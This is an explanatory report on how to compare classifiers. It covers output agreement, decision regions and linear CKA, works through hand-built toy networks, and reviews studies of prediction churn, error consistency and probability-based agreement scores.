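# Comparing classifiers by their outputs, their decision regions and their internal representations

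## What it means to compare two classifiers

A classifier is a function that assigns one label from a fixed list to every possible input. The list might have two labels, as in a spam filter, or a thousand, as in a network that sorts photographs by the kind of object they show. Engineers often end up with several classifiers that do about equally well on the same task, which raises the question of whether two classifiers that are right on the same inputs are the same model.

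Two classifiers almost never have identical parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but requiring this for them to count as the same is too strict to be useful. As *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out, many different sets of parameters can implement the same function, or nearly the same one. For example, swapping two neurons in a network, along with all their connections, changes the order of the parameters but none of the network's outputs.

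We can compare two classifiers by the labels they give on a set of data, by how they divide up all possible inputs, or by the internal activity that leads to the label. The same pair can be similar in one of these respects and different in another.

### From an input to a label

A neural network takes in a list of numbers. In an example from University of British Columbia course notes, each input is a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The network sorts the images into ten categories, so it outputs ten numbers.

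The layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" because a user never receives their results. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms many different weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. A hidden layer's representation of an input is the list of its neurons' activations in response to that input. If the layer has 512 neurons, its representation of an image is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions.

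The last layer, the readout, turns the final representation into one score per label. The classifier then outputs the label with the highest score. This step discards the scores themselves, so with two labels, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same answer as scores of 0.99 and 0.01.

Since every possible input gets a label, the classifier divides the whole input space, meaning the set of all possible inputs, including those that never occur in the data. Meilă (2022), in *Lecture Notes I*, writes the decision region of a label $y$ as

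$$D_y = \{x : f(x) = y\},$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $x$ an input. In words, the region is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives the label $y$. Decision boundaries are the points at which regions with different labels meet. Princeton University's *Decision Boundaries* describes a case simple enough to draw. A classifier stores one template per label and gives each input the label of the nearest template. The boundary between two labels then lies along the line that cuts the path between their templates in half at a right angle. Boundaries in a neural network can bend, and a single region can consist of many separate pieces.

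The input space is also far larger than any dataset. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image can take 256 values, the number of possible images has roughly 7,400 digits. Nearly all of those images look like static. The classifier would assign a label to any of them, but a test set of ten thousand photographs covers only a tiny fraction.

### Functional and representational measures

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than fifty measures for comparing networks and sorts them into two groups. Functional measures compare the networks' outputs, while representational measures compare the activations of their intermediate layers on the same inputs. Comparing the labels that two classifiers give to data points and comparing their decision regions are both functional, but the first covers only the inputs in the data, while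 the second covers all inputs.

The two groups need different mathematics because only outputs have a fixed meaning. The third score stands for the same label in both networks, whereas the third neuron in a hidden layer has no particular meaning and its position is arbitrary. For hidden layers, it therefore makes sense to use a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the columns. Klabunde and colleagues note that such a measure, if applied to outputs, would treat a network certain of one label as equivalent to a network certain of another.

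(The vocabulary is not entirely settled. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use "functional similarity" for a relation between two representations, namely that they carry the same information about a task. Two representations can stand in that relation even if the readouts on top of them give different labels.)

The comparisons also differ in the access they require. To compare labels on data points, a researcher needs only a test set and each classifier's saved predictions on it. To compare decision regions, the researcher must be able to submit any input, including ones that no dataset contains, and see the resulting label. Both work with black-box access, where only inputs and outputs are visible. Comparing representations requires the hidden activations, which in practice usually means having the network itself.

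### Output agreement

Output agreement is the share of data points on which two classifiers give the same label. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, write it as an average over $n$ inputs:

$$\text{agreement}(f, g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = g(x_i)].$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the two classifiers and $x_i$ is the $i$-th input. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The sum counts the inputs to which both classifiers give the same label, and dividing by $n$ turns the count into a share between 0 and 1. The formula does not use the correct answers, so one can compute agreement on unlabelled data.

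You can't tell how often two classifiers agree from their accuracy alone. Suppose each is right on 95% of a test set. If they make the same mistakes on the same inputs, they agree on the whole test set, but if their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 10% of it.

Being right on exactly the same inputs is a stronger condition, but classifiers that meet it can still disagree if there are more than two labels. They may both be wrong about a photograph of a fox, for example, if one labels it a dog and the other a cat. With only two labels, each input has just one wrong label, so classifiers that are right on the same test inputs also give the same label to the inputs they get wrong.

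Two classifiers can also have high agreement by chance. If two spam filters each mark 90% of messages as harmless, and their choices are independent, they will still agree on 82% of messages ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. These two filters would score zero. Klabunde and colleagues recommend measures that control for chance agreement and for error rates.

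Santos and colleagues stress that what the formula measures depends on where the $x_i$ come from. If they are drawn from the data distribution (the probabilities with which inputs occur in the data a classifier is trained and tested on), the result estimates how often the two classifiers will agree on such inputs. If they are instead drawn evenly from a stated part of the input space, the formula estimates how much of that part the two classifiers label identically. This is one form of region agreement, the share of points in a stated part of the input space, sampled by a stated rule, to which two classifiers give the same label. Any claim about region agreement has to include the sampling rule, since a different rule can produce a different number for the same two classifiers.

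### Linear CKA

Representations cannot be compared by a direct count. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that two networks may have hidden layers of different widths, and that even when the widths match, no dimension of one layer has a counterpart in the other. Subtracting one list of activations from the other is therefore meaningless.

The usual way around this is to compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. If one network places two photographs of lorries close together and a photograph of a frog far away, one can ask whether the other network does so too, whatever its individual neurons are doing. Measures of representational similarity put a number on this. One of the most widely used is linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations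 Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}.$$

$X$ is a table of activations from the first network, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each neuron. $Y$ is the same kind of table from the second network, for the same inputs in the same order, and it may have a different number of columns. Both tables are centred, which means that each column's average has been subtracted from its entries. The superscript $\top$ swaps a table's rows and columns. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

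Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ measures how strongly one neuron of the second network rises and falls with one neuron of the first across the $n$ inputs. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries. The denominator is built from the equivalent sums for each network compared with itself, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The same formula can also be read as a comparison of two tables, which makes CKA's properties easier to see. The table $XX^{\top}$ has a row and a column for each input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' representations, which measures how similar the first network makes them. $YY^{\top}$ holds the same information for the second network. Kornblith and colleagues show that multiplying these tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives the numerator of the formula. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each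 treated as one long list of numbers. Scores near 1 can make the networks seem more similar than they are, since, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees.

Four kinds of change to a representation do not change the score. Rotating or reflecting it multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^{\top} = I$, so $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$ and the table of dot products stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case of this. Scaling every activation by the same factor $c$ multiplies both the numerator and denominator by $c^2$, which cancels. Shifting every representation by the same amount has no effect because centring removes the shift.

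A similarity score should not depend on these changes, because the next layer can undo each of them by adjusting its weights and constants, so that the network still does the same thing. Training also gives no reason to prefer one orientation. Kornblith and colleagues observe that when a network's random starting weights favour no direction, training with rotated activations leads to the same distribution of outcomes as training without the rotation.

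The argument about the next layer also applies to every other invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions a thousandfold and squeezes others, because the next layer can undo it. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity score should ignore all such maps. Kornblith and colleagues disagree for two reasons. First, when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison, a score that ignores every invertible linear map must give the same result for all representations of full rank (roughly, those with no redundancy among the inputs), so it cannot distinguish between them. Second, stretching affects training, because gradient descent, the standard training method, learns along the directions of large variation first. The second reason seems deeper to me, or at least it is the one that more data would not remove.

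CKA keeps that sensitivity to stretching, so some harmless changes affect its score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling of features, duplicated features and redundant ones. Copying a neuron and splitting its outgoing weights between the two copies leaves every output the same, but the CKA score between the old layer and the new one can fall below 1. A layer that responds identically to every input has no score, because centring reduces its table to zeros and *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines linear CKA only where both norms in the denominator are positive.

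The score also depends on the inputs, just as output agreement does. Even a perfect score establishes similarity only for the sampled representations, unless the sample is rich enough to determine the rest. Khaous and Wisniewski add that researchers choose the inputs before applying any measure, so no property of the measure can make up for a poor choice.

### Where equivalence matters

The most common reason to ask whether two classifiers are equivalent is that someone wants to replace one with the other. If a bank swaps its credit model for a newer one with the same 95% accuracy, its decision could change for one applicant in ten, by the arithmetic above. Engineers call these changes churn. For the bank, output agreement on recent applications is close to the right measure, and the hidden layers hardly matter as long as new applicants resemble recent ones.

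Researchers who study the insides of networks need to compare representations. Suppose one of them has established that a direction in a hidden layer of one network tracks whether a picture contains wheels. Even if a second network gives the same labels, that does not show whether the finding carries over to it. A high CKA score makes this more plausible, but it is a single number for the whole layer, so it does not identify the corresponding direction in the second network or guarantee that there is one. Almudévar and Ortega list related reasons for comparing representations, such as finding out whether a difference in performance comes from the representation or from the part of the network that takes it as input.

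Agreement on a test set gives the least assurance about unfamiliar inputs, because two classifiers may disagree in parts of the input space that the test set did not reach. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree only because the test inputs are easy, and that inputs from outside the data distribution tend to amplify the differences between them. Santos and colleagues note that when the mix of inputs changes, the agreement between two classifiers can change by any amount even though neither decision boundary has moved.

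## Three small networks compared by hand

The differences between these measures are easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand. The three networks below are made up for this report. None of them is trained, and every number takes only a few lines of arithmetic to compute.

### The data and the networks

Each input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the unit square. Class 0 is spread evenly over a square in the lower left corner, where both coordinates are between 0 and 0.25, and class 1 over a square in the upper right corner, where both are between 0.75 and 1. Half the data come from each class. These two squares cover one eighth of the unit square, and no data occur in the rest.

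Network A has two hidden neurons, with activations $x_1$ and $10x_2$. It outputs label 1 if $x_1$ exceeds 0.5 and label 0 otherwise, so its readout ignores the second neuron. Network B has the same hidden neurons but outputs 1 if $x_2$ exceeds 0.5. Network C has one hidden neuron, with activation $x_1$, and outputs 1 if $x_1$ exceeds 0.5.

All three networks classify every data point correctly, because both coordinates are at most 0.25 in class 0 and at least 0.75 in class 1. No test set from the same distribution would distinguish them, however large.

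### A and B: one representation, different regions

A's decision boundary is a vertical line through the middle of the square, and B's is a horizontal one. The two networks agree in the lower left and upper right quarters. In the lower right quarter A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, and in the upper left quarter A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. All the data lie in the quarters where the networks agree, so output agreement on the data is 100%, while region agreement, for points drawn uniformly from the square, is 50%.

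Santos and colleagues call these two quantities distributional and geometric alignment. For fixed classifiers, geometric alignment does not change when the data change, but it does depend on where the input space ends. If the square ran from 0 to 10 in each direction and the boundaries stayed at 0.5, A and B would agree on 90.5% of it ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$), because each would output 1 on 95% of it. For inputs with no natural limits, Santos and colleagues use the range observed in the training data, which is a sensible convention.

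The linear CKA between A and B is exactly 1 on these data and on any others for which the score is defined. The two networks have identical hidden layers, so the two tables of activations in the formula are the same.

Now suppose a new cluster appears in the lower right corner, with $x_1$ above 0.75 and $x_2$ below 0.25. A and B disagree on every point in it. If the cluster makes up a fifth of the new data, output agreement falls from 100% to 80%, although neither boundary has moved. CKA stays at 1. An engineer could not use the original data to decide which network to prefer here.

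In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained a similar pair. Their labelled points lay in two opposite quadrants of a plane, and their unlabelled points covered all four. They trained one network with two readouts on top of shared hidden layers. The training rewarded each readout for fitting the labels and the pair for making nearly independent predictions on the unlabelled points. Both readouts first fitted the labelled data, then diverged into functions that relied on different features. With 20 readouts, the resulting boundaries spanned the whole set of straight lines consistent with the labels, which includes the boundaries of A and B.

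Their illustration with photographs has the same structure. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, one classifier can rely on the animal and another on the background, and both will classify such data perfectly. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to show which is right. The new cluster in the toy example serves the same purpose as that picture.

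However, Lee and colleagues had to reward disagreement to get it. They note that ordinary training tends to pick the most salient feature, even when several networks are trained. So A and B show that two networks with a shared representation and perfect test accuracy can disagree on half the input space, but they don't show how often this happens.

### A and C: the same regions, different representations

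A and C apply the same rule to the same coordinate, so their decision regions are identical. Only their hidden layers differ, because A has an extra neuron that its readout does not use.

To compute their CKA score it helps to rewrite the formula using variances and covariances. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for centred tables, the sums in the numerator are covariances multiplied by $n-1$. The denominator contains the same factor, so it cancels. Let $v$ be the variance of $x_1$, which here equals the variance of $x_2$, and let $c$ be the covariance between them. The covariances between A's neurons and C's single neuron are $v$ and $10c$. Within A, the table of variances and covariances has the entries $v$, $10c$, $10c$ and $100v$, and within C it has the single entry $v$. This gives

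$$\text{CKA}(A, C) = \frac{v^2 + 100c^2}{v\sqrt{v^2 + 200c^2 + 10{,}000v^2}}.$$

On the data, the two clusters have their centres at 0.125 and 0.875 in each coordinate, so each centre lies 0.375 from the overall average of 0.5. This contributes $0.375^2 = 0.1406$ to the variance. The spread within a cluster of width 0.25 adds $0.25^2/12 = 0.0052$, so $v = 0.1458$. Inside a cluster the two coordinates vary independently, which means that only the centres contribute to the covariance, and $c = 0.1406$. Then

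$$\text{CKA}(A, C) = \frac{1.999}{0.1458 \times 14.72} \approx 0.93.$$

For inputs drawn evenly from the whole square, $v = 1/12 = 0.0833$ and $c = 0$, because knowing one coordinate now gives no information about the other. The formula reduces to

$$\text{CKA}(A, C) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}001}} \approx 0.01.$$

The same two networks are thus almost identical by this score on one set of inputs and almost unrelated on another.

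The factor of 10 explains why the gap is so wide. It gives A's second neuron a hundred times the variance of its first, and directions with high variance dominate linear CKA. The score is therefore close to the score between C's neuron and A's second neuron alone, which is the squared correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. This is $(0.1406/0.1458)^2 \approx 0.93$ on the data and 0 on the whole square. If A's second neuron were $x_2$ instead of $10x_2$, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.71. A's outputs would stay the same, because its readout does not use this neuron.

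Other measures give different results for A and C. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sums of each network's neurons that correlate most strongly with each other. C's only neuron is also a neuron of A, so the correlation is 1 on both sets of inputs. Linear regression, which Kornblith and colleagues also discuss, gives a score that depends on the direction. A's activations predict C's perfectly, while C's account for 93% of the variance in A's on the data and 1% on the whole square. Linear regression is probably the most informative of the three measures, because it shows that A's layer contains everything in C's and more, which CKA cannot show because it is symmetric.

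The remaining pair, B and C, differs in both its regions and its representations:

| Pair | Same label on the data | Same label across the square | Linear CKA on the data | Linear CKA across the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 100% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 100% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.01 |

### How much the choice of inputs matters in practice

A representational score depends on the inputs as well as the two networks, so reporting it without the inputs leaves out part of the measurement. Collecting more points from the same two clusters would not remove this dependence, because it would only make the estimate of 0.93 more precise.

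Khaous and Wisniewski found something similar in speech models. They measured how much better pre-trained models reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels than simple spectral features do, by correlating two tables of distances. The gap was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories they compared, while keeping the number of categories fixed, moved the gap by 0.146 on average. Going from five categories to twenty-eight moved it by only 0.005.

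*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests linear CKA on a larger scale, comparing 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. It finds that the score for a given pair of models often changes from one dataset to the next, and that pairs with middling average scores vary the most. The relative order of the pairs is steadier, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the scores on one dataset and those on another. The correlation is weaker for some unusual datasets, such as medical images and photographs of aircraft. So a claim that one pair of networks is more similar than another has a fair chance of holding on new inputs, but the scores themselves are less likely to hold. The example in which the score fell from 0.93 to 0.01 was deliberately constructed to be extreme.

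One could object that A is also artificial because it has a neuron it doesn't use. *Contravariance Theory* makes this objection precise. Its theorems imply that minimal networks that solve sufficiently hard tasks must have closely matching representations if their final layers match. It measures hardness by the number of nonlinear neurons that a task forces a layer to use. The two-cluster task has a hardness of zero, because a straight line separates the classes.

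The objection has some force for the comparison of A with C, which become the same network once A loses its unused neuron. But pruning does not fix the comparison of A with B. Their readouts ignore different neurons, so pruned A keeps $x_1$ and pruned B keeps $10x_2$. Pruning lowers their CKA score from 1 to 0.93 on the data and to 0 on the whole square, without changing any output of either network.

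### Which kinds of sameness imply which

For functional comparisons, the possible conclusions form a chain:

$$\text{same regions} \Rightarrow \text{same labels on the data} \Rightarrow \text{same right answers} \Rightarrow \text{same accuracy}.$$

If two classifiers give the same label to every possible input, they give the same labels on any dataset. If they give the same labels on a dataset, they are right on the same points, and so they have the same accuracy on it. The converses of these three implications are false in general, and A and B provide a counterexample to each.

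If we add two clusters of class 1 to the original data, one in the lower right corner and one in the upper left, we have four clusters, all the same size. Of the two new clusters, A classifies only the lower right one correctly, and B only the upper left one. Both classify the original two clusters correctly, so each has an accuracy of 75%, but they agree on only half the data.

Two classifiers with that accuracy cannot disagree more than this. According to Klabunde and colleagues, if the error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share of points with different labels is at least $|e_1 - e_2|$ and at most $e_1 + e_2$ (or 1, if the sum is larger). With two error rates of 25%, the share can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. With two error rates of zero, both limits are zero. Equal accuracy therefore does imply the same labels on the data when both classifiers are perfect, which is why the original two clusters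 could not provide the counterexample.

Two classifiers that are right on the same inputs must give the same labels on the data when there are two classes, but not necessarily when there are more. We can show this with three classes by adding to the original data a single cluster of the same size in the lower right corner, belonging to a new class 2. A and B are both right on classes 0 and 1, but neither ever outputs 2, so both are wrong on all of class 2 and have an accuracy of two thirds. However, A labels the new cluster 1 and B labels it 0, so they disagree on a third of the data.

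A and B give identical labels on the original data but divide the square differently, so the first step does not hold in reverse. Lee and colleagues define two functions as equivalent with respect to a dataset when they agree on every point in it. By this definition, A and B are equivalent on the two original clusters, but not once the data include the lower right corner.

Representations do not fit at one end of this chain. If two networks have identical representations for every possible input and identical readouts, their regions are identical. With different readouts, the regions can differ, as A and B show. Swapping the two labels in A's readout even gives a network that has the same hidden layer as A but disagrees with it on every input. A and C show that identical regions do not require identical representations. Klabunde and colleagues state that if two networks' outputs differ, their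 representations must differ at some layer, unless the readouts account for the difference in outputs.

Identical representations are also a stricter requirement than a CKA score of 1. Suppose we halve all of A's activations but keep its readout, which outputs 1 only if the first neuron exceeds 0.5. The CKA score between the halved and original activations is 1, because CKA ignores uniform scaling. But the first neuron can no longer exceed 0.5, so the network outputs 0 for every input unless we also adjust the readout to the new scale.

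A small change in the hidden layer can matter just as much. We can add a third neuron to A, $h = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$, and have the readout output 1 if $x_1 - 10h$ exceeds 0.5. On the original data $x_1$ never exceeds $x_2$ by more than 0.25, so $h$ is always zero, the labels stay the same, and the CKA score between the old and new networks is exactly 1. Across the whole square $h$ varies, but so little compared with $10x_2$ that the score is still above 0.9999. But the two networks give different labels on about 11% of the square, in a triangle along its bottom edge.

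## Networks trained repeatedly on the same task, compared by their outputs

Networks A and B are hand-made, so their disagreement on half the square does not show how much trained networks differ. To measure that, researchers train the same architecture several times on the same task, changing only the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. They then compare the labels the networks give on a test set.

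### Fifty transformers and one number-theory task

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence and weighs its positions against one another. An elliptic curve is, roughly, the set of solutions to an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Its rank indicates how plentiful its rational solutions are, with finitely many at rank 0 and infinitely many at rank 1. For each curve, the networks received its first 128 Frobenius traces, rescaled. The trace at a prime $p$ is $p + 1$ minus the number of points on the curve in arithmetic modulo $p$.

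The data were all 62,298 curves of rank 0 or 1 with a conductor of at most 10,000 (the conductor is a whole number that reflects a curve's arithmetic complexity). Konda kept a fifth of them, about 12,460 curves, for testing. On average the networks were right on 98.7% of the rank 0 curves and 99.5% of the rank 1 curves. The mean output agreement on the test set was 99.2% across the 1,225 possible pairs of networks, and every pair was above 98.8%.

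The networks' parameters looked very different. For each pair of networks, Konda averaged the parameters in 21 different proportions, from all of one network to all of the other, and defined the barrier between the two as one minus the lowest accuracy of any mixture. Barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 with a mean of 0.556, so the lowest accuracy averaged about 44%, worse than a coin toss. Konda concludes that all 50 networks effectively compute the same function with different parameters.

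The barriers are weak evidence for or against the claim that the two networks compute the same function, because Konda did not align their neurons before averaging them. As Konda also notes, averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself can produce a much worse network, even though the two compute exactly the same function. The claim therefore has to rest mostly on the 99.2% figure.

Most of that figure follows from accuracy alone. The average network is wrong on about 0.9% of the test set, weighted by the number of curves of each rank. Because there are only two labels, two such networks must agree on at least 98.2% of the test set, even if they never make the same mistake. In a typical pair, each network gets about 110 curves wrong, of which about 60 are mistakes they share and about 50 are its own. They therefore disagree on about 100 curves, compared with about 220 if they shared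 no mistakes.

Konda's second argument uses the spread of the disagreement rates. They all lie between 0.5% and 1.2%, with no sign of separate groups of networks, and Konda takes this as the pattern to expect from one shared function plus small independent errors. If training had found two quite different solutions, two networks with the same solution should agree noticeably more often than two networks with different solutions. But this difference would appear only if the two solutions gave different labels to some of the test curves.

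They might not, because the traces at prime positions determine the rest of a curve's 128 traces. The 26th trace, for example, is the product of the 2nd and the 13th. One network could use position 26 where another uses positions 2 and 13, and the two could agree on every elliptic curve. If someone changed only the 26th number, the two networks could give different labels. Konda took the network whose outputs were most typical of the 50 and swapped activations between curves one position at a time. Positions 9, 25 and 26 were among the ten with the largest effect. Konda found a broadly similar flow of information in a sample of the other networks. This is some evidence that the networks work alike, but it comes from looking inside them and not from the agreement score.

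A number theorist could fairly reply that sequences that no elliptic curve can produce don't matter. If the function is only meant to apply to elliptic curves, "effectively the same" is a much more reasonable description.

### Churn

Most tasks leave more room for disagreement. Churn is one minus the output agreement of two training runs. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured it for ResNets, a widely used family of image networks, in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. They trained each network ten times on the same data. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

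| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn | Churn on images one run got right | Churn on images one run got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

Accuracy varied little across the ten networks, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, but any two of them gave different labels to about one ImageNet image in seven. Much of the churn is on images that one run had already got wrong, which matters less because the user would have received a wrong answer anyway. The fourth column is more worrying because it covers only images that one run classified correctly. On ImageNet, a second run with the same accuracy got 5.9% of those images wrong.

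Bhojanapalli and colleagues also looked for the causes of churn, using a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10. On a CPU, churn was 8.0% with nothing held fixed. Fixing the order of the data barely changed it (7.9%), while fixing the initial weights reduced it to 5.7% and fixing both reduced it to zero. On a GPU, churn was still 3.7% with both fixed. GPUs do not always carry out arithmetic in exactly the same way, and the weights of different runs had diverged within 100 training steps.

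These figures are five years old and come from networks that are small by current standards. Later measurements suggest that many predictions still change between training runs, at least where data are scarce. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied nine chemistry benchmarks. Between two training runs, accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the test predictions changed. On BACE, where the task is to predict whether a molecule blocks a particular enzyme, accuracy differed by 1.8 points and 16.1% of the predictions changed.

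Their runs differed in training data as well as seed, though, because each network trained on its own resample of the training set. Two such resamples share only about 40% of the original examples. The data seem to account for much of the churn. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample with different seeds did not reliably reduce it, but averaging five trained on different resamples cut it by 40% to 54% on every benchmark. So these numbers are closer to the churn a laboratory would see after retraining its model on new measurements than to what Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured.

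*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, with one metric for how much the overall score varies across seeds and another for how often individual predictions match.

### Error consistency

Churn is hard to separate from accuracy because two networks with 99% accuracy have much less room to disagree than two with 75%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score called error consistency that corrects for this. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, and compares how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance.

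Take two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs. If their mistakes never overlap, exactly one of them is wrong on 20% of inputs, so they match in correctness on 80%. If they make mistakes on exactly the same inputs, they match on 100%. If their mistakes are independent, they match on 82%, by the same arithmetic as for the two spam filters earlier. Now suppose they actually match on 95%. That is 13 points more than chance, out of a possible 18:

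$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.95 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.72.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of matches and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. The score is 0 if the classifiers match as often as independent ones would, 1 if they always match, and negative if they match less often than expected by chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives $\kappa$ a more concrete meaning. It models the second classifier as copying the first one's result, right or wrong, on a share of inputs, and as being right or wrong independently on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, that share equals $\kappa$. In the example, copying on 72% of inputs and matching by chance on 82% of the other 28% gives the agreement rate, $0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.82 \approx 0.95$.

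The formula is Cohen's kappa. For the spam filters it was applied to the labels, and here it is applied to whether each label is correct. The choice matters a lot for the elliptic curves. The two ranks are about equally common, so two networks that labelled curves at random would agree half the time, and kappa computed from labels is about 0.98. Kappa computed from correctness is only about 0.55, because the baseline is a pair of networks that are 99% accurate but make unrelated mistakes. The label-based value mostly reflects that both networks learned the task. The correctness-based value is much more useful for judging whether they learned it in the same way.

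The published averages are enough to work out approximate scores for the other experiments too:

| Task | Accuracy | Same label | Both right or both wrong | Expected by chance | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves (Konda) | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 88.7% | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 73.3% | 73.2% | 83.3% | 60.8% | 0.57 |
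| ImageNet (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 76.0% | 84.8% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 0.76 |
| BACE (Prastalo and Jablonka) | 77.9% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 65.6% | 0.53 |

By this measure, the 50 transformers are no more alike than ResNets retrained on CIFAR-10. Their raw agreement is five points higher because they are more accurate. The ImageNet networks make the most similar mistakes, even though they disagree on 15% of images. These results don't refute Konda, since 100 disputed curves out of 12,460 is a small number for most purposes, but 99.2% agreement is weaker evidence of a shared function than it looks.

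To find out whether two systems use the same strategy, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet networks with one another and with people, on ordinary photographs and on altered images such as line drawings and silhouettes. On the altered images, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were, and the highest consistency score, 0.793, was between two networks with different designs and very different depths (18 and 121 layers). On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the score was 0.331 between people but 0.068 between a standard ResNet and people. The gap between networks and people has since narrowed but not closed. *LAION-C* (2025) reports scores of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on its own distorted images.

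Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always give the same output but reach it by different steps. In practice, even the necessary condition can't be applied strictly, because networks that differ only in their seed score well below 1 on error consistency.

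The correction for accuracy is also incomplete. If one classifier is right on 90% of inputs and the other on 70%, they can be both right or both wrong on at most 80%, which caps $\kappa$ at about 0.41 however similar their methods are. Klein and colleagues show that $\kappa$ is 0 if exactly one classifier is perfect and undefined if both are. Networks A and B are both perfect on their data, so their error consistency is undefined.

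The score also varies with the choice of test inputs. Klein and colleagues measured this variation by bootstrapping, which meant resampling the inputs many times and recomputing the score each time. In simulations with a true score of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs, and it was widest for classifiers that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They recommend at least 1,000 inputs and an accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed an influential comparison of 52 vision models with people, the gap between models and people remained, but each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

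The elliptic-curve networks are far above that recommended accuracy. For a single pair of them, the chance selection of test curves could move the count of 100 disagreements by about 20 either way, and $\kappa$ by about 0.1. The difference between 0.55 and 0.57 is therefore too small to interpret.

### Scores that use confidence

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. This doesn't matter with two labels, because two wrong answers must then be the same, but the ImageNet figures imply that both networks are wrong, with different labels, on about 6% of images. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) list this as one of two weaknesses in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The other is that the score ignores confidence. If one network gives two labels probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the networks count as disagreeing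 although their outputs barely differ.

Their alternative, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula as kappa but calculates observed and expected agreement from the models' probabilities. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The average of this sum over all questions replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$. For the baseline, they assume two independent models that each put their average probability of the correct option on that option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. CAPA reduces to error consistency if there are two options and every model puts probability 1 on its chosen answer. Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to language models and found that more capable models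 tend to make more similar mistakes.

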